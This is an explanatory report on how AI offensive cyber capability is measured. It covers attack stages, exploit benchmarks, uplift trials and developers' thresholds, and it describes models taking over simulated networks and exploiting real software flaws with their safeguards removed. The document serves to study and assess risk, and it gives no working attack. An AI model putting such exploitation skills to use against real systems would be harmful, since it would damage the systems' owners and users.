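# Sources and biases in evidence on AI offensive cyber capabilities

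## What is being measured, and who produces the evidence?

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to break into, control or damage computer systems, or help someone do so, whether or not anyone uses that ability. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gained much of it as they became better at writing and analysing code. Defenders use the same skills to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

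Several groups need to know how capable a given model is at offensive cyber operations. Developers have promised to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, once it reaches certain levels of ability. Governments issue warnings based on test results, and security teams have to decide how quickly to patch. The question drew wide attention in 2026, when Anthropic announced a leap in the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating. Nobody can measure this ability directly from a model's internals, so everyone relies on evidence produced by a particular method, often by someone with a stake in the result.

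### The stages of an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from the developer Google DeepMind, divides a serious break-in into seven stages, based on a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file or tool (weaponisation), gets it to the victim (delivery) and triggers a flaw so that it runs (exploitation). The attacker then makes sure it stays on the machine (installation), opens a channel for remote orders (command and control), and steals, spies or destroys (actions on objectives). People have already tried to use AI at every stage. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 such attempts, and their examples include researching a target's infrastructure, adding encryption to malware, writing more persuasive fraudulent business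 emails and automating the theft of data from hijacked Gmail accounts.

Tests focus mostly on two easily confused skills in the middle of this sequence. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, gives the example of a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write data beyond the memory meant for it. Discovery here is spotting the faulty line of code, while exploit development, which can be much harder, is working out the exact input that corrupts memory so that the attacker's own commands run. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it.

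In ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws in widely used software, the model is given a description of each flaw and must build an attack that uses it. A model could therefore score very well and still be mediocre at finding flaws that nobody has pointed out. In June 2026, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen sets of cyber tests, most of them on building exploits, but found no test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve.

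To run a whole operation, an attacker has to get in, move from one machine to the next, collect passwords, avoid notice and recover from mistakes, sometimes over weeks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that most evaluations test only isolated skills. They add that success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot read. Rodriguez and colleagues criticised evaluators for concentrating on exploitation and often overlooking reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where models also showed significant potential. Even a complete set of exploit scores therefore covers a fairly small part of what attackers do.

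### How the tests work

The most common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task. The model has to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", from a deliberately vulnerable system, and a computer can check the answer.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent, a model that can run commands and act on the results, must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built one called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and would take a human about 20 hours. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute moved beyond capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) because they were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

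Models attempt these tasks through a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, returns the output of its commands and prompts it to continue. The scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. UK government staff who used models to look for flaws in code considered the design of the set-up most important, and reported in *When AI leaves the lab* that many leading and near-leading models performed comparably in a good one.

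Testers also set a token budget, a cap on how many tokens (word fragments) the model may process in one attempt. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its harder CTFs and 100 million on its ranges. Many evaluators allow far less, so a failure may only mean that the model ran out of budget, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

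### Capability, uplift and harm

Headlines about "AI hacking" tend to mix three quantities. Capability is what a model can do when its safeguards are off. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Real-world harm is the damage attackers actually do to people's systems. One of these can be high while another is low, so they don't form a single scale with harm at the far end.

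To measure capability, testers have to remove the refusals and filters that developers build in. AISI did so for a test it published on 1 December 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra attacked a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network in every completed run. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards apply. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the institute also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

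Measuring uplift requires human participants. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI access had mostly statistically insignificant effects on whether participants completed an attack from start to finish. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained people. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals also hindered the participants with AI access. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups.

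RAND researchers later gave the same challenges to newer models running as agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running models available in April 2026, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers typed simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process hung.

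The two results are compatible. The models had improved in the meantime, and an agent that types its own commands requires much less of its user than a chatbot that gives advice, though the comparison cannot separate those two causes. The second exercise tested capability, with no novices and no control group, so the conclusion that novices can now do this is an inference. It is plausible, given how little the researchers contributed, but a trial with real beginners would be needed to confirm it. Conversely, anyone who took the weak uplift from 2025 chatbots as a sign of weak models would have had little reason to expect the April result.

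For uplift to lead to harm, someone must also want to attack, pick a target, gain a first foothold and evade whoever is watching the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI listing several of these barriers, along with monitoring by AI developers. Defenders can use AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that attack-only tests don't account for that help.

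Harm can also rise without any advance in the best models' capabilities. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed this largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which attackers pair with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. A count of such incidents is good evidence about attackers' habits and neglected patches, but poor evidence about the strongest models, which may not have been used in them.

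### Five sources of evidence

Most of what anyone knows about these three quantities comes from five kinds of source, each with its own view and its own paymaster.

| Source | What it can reveal | What stays hidden | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | How models compare on tasks that others can often inspect and rerun | Unreleased models; behaviour on live, defended networks | Public grants and universities, sometimes companies |
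| Developers | Their newest models before release, with safeguards off; misuse on their own services | Use of their models outside their own services; for readers, whatever the developer leaves unpublished | The developers themselves |
| Government institutes and paid testers | Performance on private tests, sometimes before release | Whatever lies outside the access a developer grants; most real misuse | Taxpayers; for paid testers, the client, which may be a developer or a government |
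| Expert judgement | Questions that no test reaches, such as future trends and the cost of an attack | Direct observation; often the evidence behind an opinion | Whoever commissions the exercise |
| Reports of real attacks | What attackers did, and to whom | Attacks that nobody noticed; often AI's share in the result | Security companies, developers, victims and taxpayers |

The rows overlap more than the table shows. The Google DeepMind paper is a developer's work, but its 50 CTF tasks came from an outside firm, Pattern Labs. It also reports its own survey of experts on the relative cost of each stage of past attacks, and some of its examples of misuse come from Google's own threat intelligence, so it combines four of the five sources. In the research row, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) declares funding from the European Innovation Council and no competing interests, but its code has a dual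 open and proprietary licence, so research and product can be hard to separate.

Expert judgement ranges from a single specialist's opinion to a government's formal assessment. The NCSC says in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* that its assessments combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. This mixture gives its analysts a wider view than any laboratory has, but outsiders cannot check the classified part.

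Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm, but they often contain little detail about how it happened. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that some services were still offline a week later. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* noted that the government had not identified the tools or methods. Without those details, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether AI made the attack possible or only made it quicker. Counting incidents does not solve the problem because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a rising count may reflect AI assistance or simply better detection.

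### Bias and noise

Every one of these sources makes errors, and the errors come in two kinds. Noise is scatter: a model has a lucky run, or a trial happens to recruit unusually able novices. Bias is error with a consistent direction. As a rough formula,

measured result = true value + bias + noise.

Repeating a test reduces random error but not bias. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that 30 per cent is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, so the result is consistent with a true rate of 20 or 40 per cent. Forty attempts would halve the standard error. But if the token budget cut off attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the measured rate would still be too low after forty attempts under the same budget.

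Noise also affects the uplift trial. Suppose 40 novices had AI access, 40 did not, and about half of all participants finished. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 18 points would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. An insignificant result from a small trial is therefore compatible with either no effect or quite a large one.

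Whether a biased result understates or overstates depends on the question it is used to answer. Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones probably understates its capability, because the model was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token cap and AISI expected it to do better with more. But the score probably overstates how well the model would do against a well-guarded company, because the test network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The two errors do not cancel out, since they concern different quantities and nobody knows the size of either.

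Some biases come from the test method, like that token cap, and others from the tester's stake in the outcome. A tester can bias the evidence without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to run, when to stop improving the scaffold and which results to publish.

Tests are also better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. In cyber tests, success is evidence of danger only if the model did not see the answers in training, because a model that did can succeed without the skill. Failure almost never shows that a model is safe, because the test used one scaffold, one budget and one set of prompts,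 and an attacker can try others.

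## How do academic researchers measure cyber capability?

Academic researchers mostly measure cyber capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. They publish the tasks so others can rerun them, and developers run many of the same tests on their own models before release. Since 2024 the tasks have moved from contest puzzles towards attacks on flaws in real browsers and operating systems, because models kept reaching top scores on the older tests.

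### The older benchmarks

Cybench consists of 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions. The model gets credit for a task if it submits the right flag, and the usual reported score is the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt without guidance. The tasks come from contest organisers, so they have known solutions, and the programs involved are fairly small.

CyberGym replaces the puzzles with 1,507 vulnerabilities already found and fixed in 188 software projects. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the program. A grading script runs the input on the flawed and fixed versions, and gives credit only if the flawed one crashes and the fixed one doesn't. This rules out most crashes with other causes. But a crash proves only that an input can reach the flaw, which is still well short of what an attacker needs.

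CVE-Bench gives the model 40 web applications with flaws listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws. The model succeeds if it achieves any one of eight results, such as reading private files or gaining extra privileges. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best agents in the original CVE-Bench study had a success rate of no more than 13 per cent. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 applications in a harder form, in which the model sees neither the source code nor a description of the flaw.

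All three tests are now saturated or nearly so, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym. OpenAI dropped CVE-Bench for the same reason in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied that model. A saturated test is still good evidence that models can do the tested task, but it is useless for ranking the best ones, because a new model that ties with an old one at the top may be no better or far better.

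### From a crash to a takeover

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step after CyberGym. The model gets an input that already triggers a flaw and must turn that input into a takeover. It also gets the source code and a description of the flaw, but not the repair, which would reveal the cause. Of the original 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg; 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser; and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

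The target machine holds a flag, a random string that can be read only by code with privileges the model is not supposed to have. Submitting the flag therefore shows that the model ran its own commands with those privileges. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt to check that the attack used the assigned flaw rather than an easier one.

That check greatly widened Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models were nearly level on the raw count, with 226 and 210 flags captured, a difference of 8 per cent. After the check, the scores were 157 and 120, a difference of 31 per cent. The stricter count is useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. But an attacker would not care which flaw let him in, so the raw count is arguably the better measure of offensive capability.

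By default, ExploitGym also switches off standard defences, such as the random placement of code and data in memory, which makes their locations hard for an attacker to predict. Its headline scores therefore measure attacks on deliberately weakened software. When Wang and colleagues turned those defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

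Each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw. In a six-hour run, the older Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past the second hour. A short time limit therefore shrinks the measured gap between strong and weak models.

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far a failing model got. The benchmark has 41 flaws, all in the JavaScript engine V8, and keeps the engine's normal defences switched on. It gives the model the patch for each flaw and divides the route to a takeover into 16 steps on five levels. The upper levels consist of what exploit writers call primitives, which are reusable abilities such as reading any chosen address in memory.

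The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws three models reached each level in May 2026, in the benchmark's standard set-up.

| Level | Steps | What the model has to show | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Its input runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggering | 3 | The flawed version misbehaves and the repaired one does not | 37 | 27 | 23 |
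| Engine primitives | 4 | It can read and write memory inside V8's protective "sandbox" | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| General primitives | 5 | It can locate, read or write memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Control | 2 | It can redirect the program, then run code of its own choosing | 18 | 1 | 0 |

A program does the grading, without a judge model. To test whether a model can read memory, the program places a random number at some address, calls the model's code with that address and checks whether the code returns the same number. It repeats this three times with new numbers and a rearranged memory, so a memorised answer fails. For the final step, the model's code must give the running program's main thread a random name, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

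Under pass-or-fail scoring, all eight publicly available models in the May panel would have scored zero in the standard set-up. The ladder shows differences between them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro building engine primitives on 16 flaws and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 on none. This makes the test useful as an early warning, but the average number of steps does not measure how close a model is to a takeover. The lower steps are easy, and a model can complete several without coming anywhere near one.

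The two teams also limit models' effort differently. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one command, because a time limit penalises models whose provider responds slowly. They note that the number of turns varied about eightfold between models under ExploitGym's two-hour limit.

### Hidden ceilings

Wang and colleagues took real flaws largely as they found them, without establishing that every one could lead to a takeover. Some probably can't. A bug may crash a program without giving an attacker anything to build on. In private correspondence with Epoch AI, the benchmark's authors estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws permit full exploitation with the defences off. A raw score therefore needs adjusting:

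share of exploitable flaws solved = raw score / share of flaws that are exploitable.

Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5 per cent of all 898 flaws, but between 25 and 29 per cent of the estimated number that can be exploited at all. The correction matters more for higher scores. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, Astra reached 42.4 per cent, which is between 61 and 71 per cent of the estimated ceiling. A future model that scored 65 per cent could already have solved every exploitable flaw.

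The two raw scores aren't directly comparable, because the test changed in between. OpenAI ran an updated version with 869 flaws (502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel), without internet access and with a cap on tokens instead of time. If all 29 missing tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise a ceiling of 65 per cent only to about 67. It is safer to compare scores within OpenAI's own table, where its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3 per cent and Anthropic's best listed model scored 30.4.

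The ceiling, meaning the share of flaws that can be exploited at all, is itself uncertain. A successful attack proves that a flaw is exploitable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it isn't, so the results can only raise the minimum. By May, all the runs together had exploited 239 of the 898 flaws, or 27 per cent, and Astra's result has since raised the proven share above 40 per cent. Nobody has proved a maximum. Epoch AI assumed a ceiling of 65 per cent and found that any ceiling of 50 per cent or more gave much the same results.

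This uncertainty also makes it harder to interpret results when a model gives up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, partly because the newer model often stopped early after judging the flaw unexploitable. That judgement would have been correct on about a third of the tasks, and readers can't tell from the score whether the model showed good judgement or lacked persistence.

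| Benchmark | Tasks | Estimated ceiling | Standing in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 contest puzzles | None reported | Saturated |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws, to crash | About 95%, as some descriptions are too vague | Essentially saturated |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications | None reported | Retired by OpenAI as saturated |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws, later 869, to exploit | 60–70% | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
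| ExploitBench | 41 V8 flaws, 16 steps each | 100% | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |

ExploitBench went from hard to solved in under four months. Experts knew or strongly suspected that each of its flaws allowed a takeover, so a perfect or near-perfect score was possible. Under OpenAI's scoring, Astra's perfect result means that it took over the engine at least once in five attempts on every flaw. OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated because Astra's training data could have included old flaws. Astra scored 39 per cent on a newer set of 20 V8 flaws, which OpenAI assembled from the summer of 2026. The highest possible score on that set is unknown, since some of the flaws may not allow a takeover. Of the public tests in the table, only ExploitGym could still separate the strongest models that autumn.

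### How many attempts count

Models don't perform the same way twice, so a score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, testers make n attempts (at least k of them), count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n would all be failures.

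If a model succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 14/16, or 12.5 per cent, for k = 1. For k = 12, C(14, 12) is 91 and C(16, 12) is 1,820, so the result is 1 − 91/1,820, or 95 per cent. This is because a draw of 12 omits four attempts and misses both successes only if both are among those four, which happens one time in 20.

Both numbers accurately describe the same 16 attempts, but a reader who saw only one of them would form a very different picture of the model. The example is based on OpenAI's practice, as quoted by Epoch AI, of making 16 attempts at each of its CTF exercises and reporting pass@12. ExploitGym reports pass@1, and ExploitBench combined the best results of three attempts, so percentages from these tests are not interchangeable.

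When k is close to n, a single success can also change the estimate sharply. Out of 16 attempts, one lucky success raises the pass@12 estimate from zero to 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 95 per cent. If the model's true success rate is 12.5 per cent and its attempts are independent, the true chance of at least one success in 12 is 1 − 0.875¹², or about 80 per cent. The estimates average out to that value over many sets of 16 attempts, but the estimate from any one set may be far from it.

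A reader also cannot work out pass@k for a whole benchmark from its average pass@1. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every task had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have solved about 96 per cent. The actual figure was lower because Sol solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

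The right value of k, the number of attempts allowed, depends on the attacker. Someone testing a copy of the software on their own machine can fail unnoticed as often as their budget allows, so a high k is fair. Against a live target, the first failure may alert the defenders. In an Anthropic post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers may get only one chance to use an exploit, so reliable exploits are more valuable.

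### RAND's trial with human participants

Benchmarks measure what a model does by itself. The most direct attempt so far to measure uplift, meaning how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, is a RAND trial in which Aguirre and colleagues randomly chose which participants had access to AI. People who choose to use AI may differ in skill or enthusiasm from people who don't. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the difference in completion rates between the groups estimates the effect of access.

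The participants ranged from novices to technically trained people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI group used 2025 chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

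The trial estimated that AI raised completion more for novices than for technical participants, and that it helped novices most on the opening questions in the chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started but didn't speed up everything that followed. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither figure was statistically significant.

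The speed figures call for extra caution because they compare only the people who finished, and randomisation does not ensure that the finishers in each group are alike. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise not have finished, their slow times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true gain for any given person would be larger than it looks.

The trial was also far too small to settle whether AI helps technical participants. RAND estimated that AI raised their completion rate on the easiest chain by 5 percentage points. If about half of them finish without AI, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of that size. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so even a much larger trial could not have revealed a modest benefit on those chains. The chatbots also kept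 their safeguards, so the estimates reflect both what the models could do and how often they refused.

Evidence from a contest suggests the opposite about who benefits. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (March 2026) reported results from a three-day competition run by the company Hack The Box, in which 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained most, and less-skilled teams did worse. But teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the others to begin with. Directing an agent through 36 contest tasks also differs from asking a chatbot for help with a first attack. The two findings leave open whether AI mainly narrows differences in skill or amplifies them.

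### What changed by April 2026

Sperisen and colleagues later tested agents on the same challenges, using two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved even the challenges that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve in eight hours.

To separate the effect of newer models from the effect of the agent format, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models in a chat window.

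Some evidence from 2025 suggests that the chat format limited the use of capability that models already had. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5, one of the models in RAND's trial, in three live hacking contests. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th of 368 active teams. Operators from the non-profit Palisade Research either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a two-line request for a solution or used OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5 could therefore beat most contest teams with very little guidance, while people with chatbots of that generation gained little that RAND could detect. The comparison is rough because contest puzzles in cryptography are not chains of attack, the paper's worked examples came from the stronger Pro version of GPT-5, and the operators knew enough to recognise a wrong answer and send back the error message.

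The time and cost reported for the agents may be slightly too low. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, so that run took less time and money than a fresh start would have. The whole set cost under $20, so the conclusion would hold even if the true cost were several times higher.

The result is also a problem for the method, because a set of challenges that almost no one could finish in January was close to saturated by April. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders who can notice an attack and respond. They concede that such tests cost much more and that the results would be harder to compare across laboratories, because they depend on how good the defenders are.

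### Do these tests measure risk?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that even a perfect capability test would leave out much of what determines harm. Risk assessment in other fields involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency by testing whether the model can do the job reliably. But frequency also depends on whether criminals adopt the model, which is more likely if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little skill and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it and whether it enables anything new.

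Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's count fell sharply that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If that is right, phishing was limited by the supply of web addresses rather than the quality of the writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how fluently a model writes would measure the wrong skill.

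The general argument that adoption matters more than the best model's score is sound, and it has a precedent in security research. Thousands of papers have studied images altered to fool image-recognition systems, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking absence of documented attacks that used the method to cause harm. Their reassurance about language models has held up less well. They judged the risk moderate after testing chat assistants, which answered most requests but with middling accuracy. RAND's second study showed that agents have since changed two of the adoption factors they identified, cost and required skill. Britain's NCSC has reported a rise in attacks with cheap AI tools, which supports the argument about adoption but also means that attackers are already adopting AI.

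Adoption data also arrive too late for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because they are collected only after attacks have begun. Capability tests are among the few kinds of evidence available before release, so it makes sense to interpret them better. Zhang proposes that testers state in advance which attacker they have in mind, using six attributes that include technical skill, money, organisation and time. Most benchmarks leave these assumptions unstated. ExploitGym's original set-up, for instance, in effect assumes an attacker who already has an input that triggers the flaw and who gives the model two hours and one attempt. That might describe a criminal in a hurry, but not an intelligence service.

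### The researchers' own biases

Academics have no model to sell, but their position has its own drawbacks, one of which is openness. Lee and Brumley released their code, their test environments and the transcripts of every publicly available model. Anyone can therefore check the work, but the material can also end up in later models' training data and raise their scores. ExploitGym is less exposed to this problem because many of its flaws have no complete public exploit. Live contests with newly written tasks, which Reworr and colleagues used, avoid the problem for a while, but nobody can rerun the contest afterwards.

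Academic scores will tend to understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model, because researchers can afford only limited testing. One attempt by GPT-5.5 at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks cost about $31,000, based on the paper's estimate of $34.55 per task. Mythos Preview's three runs at each of the 41 ExploitBench flaws would come to about $25,000. Wang and colleagues limited their six-hour experiment to two models because of the expense. By contrast, OpenAI's experts let Astra work on a single browser for 29 hours with up to 64 subordinate agents.

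Access is the most serious constraint. Without special permission, a researcher who tests a commercial model may measure its filters instead of its capabilities. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, every attempt failed, and in 88 per cent of cases the filter stopped the agent before it took any action. The same model scored 120 under a programme that OpenAI runs for approved security researchers. By controlling access, OpenAI in effect decided whether the academic literature would report a score of 120 or zero for that model.

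The dependence went further for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic ran on both benchmarks, according to Cheng and colleagues. Anthropic gave its ExploitBench transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results, but the public collection omits those transcripts. Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview received an additional instruction file on ExploitGym, whereas Anthropic's post describes the prompts as identical for all models. Anthropic's runs also had only a Claude-based judge, while the academics' runs had two judges from different companies. In a check against human experts on 58 attacks, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both too generous. At that rate, it would have wrongly credited Mythos Preview with about five of its 157 tasks, far too few to explain its lead over GPT-5.5.

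Academic and industry evidence are less separate than the universities' names suggest. Seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and two of those seven also signed the Anthropic post announcing that Mythos Preview had come top. According to the paper, the academic authors designed the benchmark and the method, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access and helped run some experiments. The results show no sign of favouritism, and each of the three companies had a reason to watch the others. Future work is a greater concern, because a group that needs early access to the next model has an incentive to stay on good terms with its developer. It could therefore avoid running critical tests, and readers would have no way to know.

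## How does a developer's system card turn test results into a verdict?

An academic benchmark ends with a score, but a developer must also decide what the score means for a model it wants to release. It explains that decision in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The developer first imagines a harmful scenario and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its promised safeguards take effect. It then chooses tests as proxies for that ability, judges from the results whether the model has reached the threshold, applies the corresponding safeguards, and publishes its account. Each step involves a choice by the developer, so two honest companies could test the same model and reach different verdicts.

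### The scenario and the threshold

Developers usually start from the worst outcomes they can foresee. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, suggests in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) looking at past disasters such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. Developers then work out who might attack, which flaws the attackers would use, and at which steps AI would help them most.

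OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021. When OpenAI applied the framework to cyberattacks, it concentrated on sustained campaigns and set aside phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse. A model could therefore help with the cheap AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 and still fall outside OpenAI's main scenario. Meta, by contrast, gave large-scale fraud its own threshold.

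| Developer | Level | What the model can do | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find new flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, with no person helping, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | April 2025 |
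| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | In force January 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automatically take over a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as full patching | In force January 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | In force January 2026 |
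| Meta | Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | In force January 2026 |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold | "Cyber operations" listed as a capability to investigate | May 2025, since superseded |

Meta's Cyber 1 is the easiest of these to test, because a tester could build a fully patched network and see whether the model takes it over. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which no test measures directly. OpenAI's levels fall in between, since someone has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and said that Critical sounded "extremely high". Less than a year and a half after adopting the wording, OpenAI declared that a model had reached Critical.

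The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift is "significant", and that this makes it hard to compare verdicts between companies. OpenAI's descriptions of its High level also vary. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) includes models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, but the examples in OpenAI's framework are about automation, which is a harder standard to meet.

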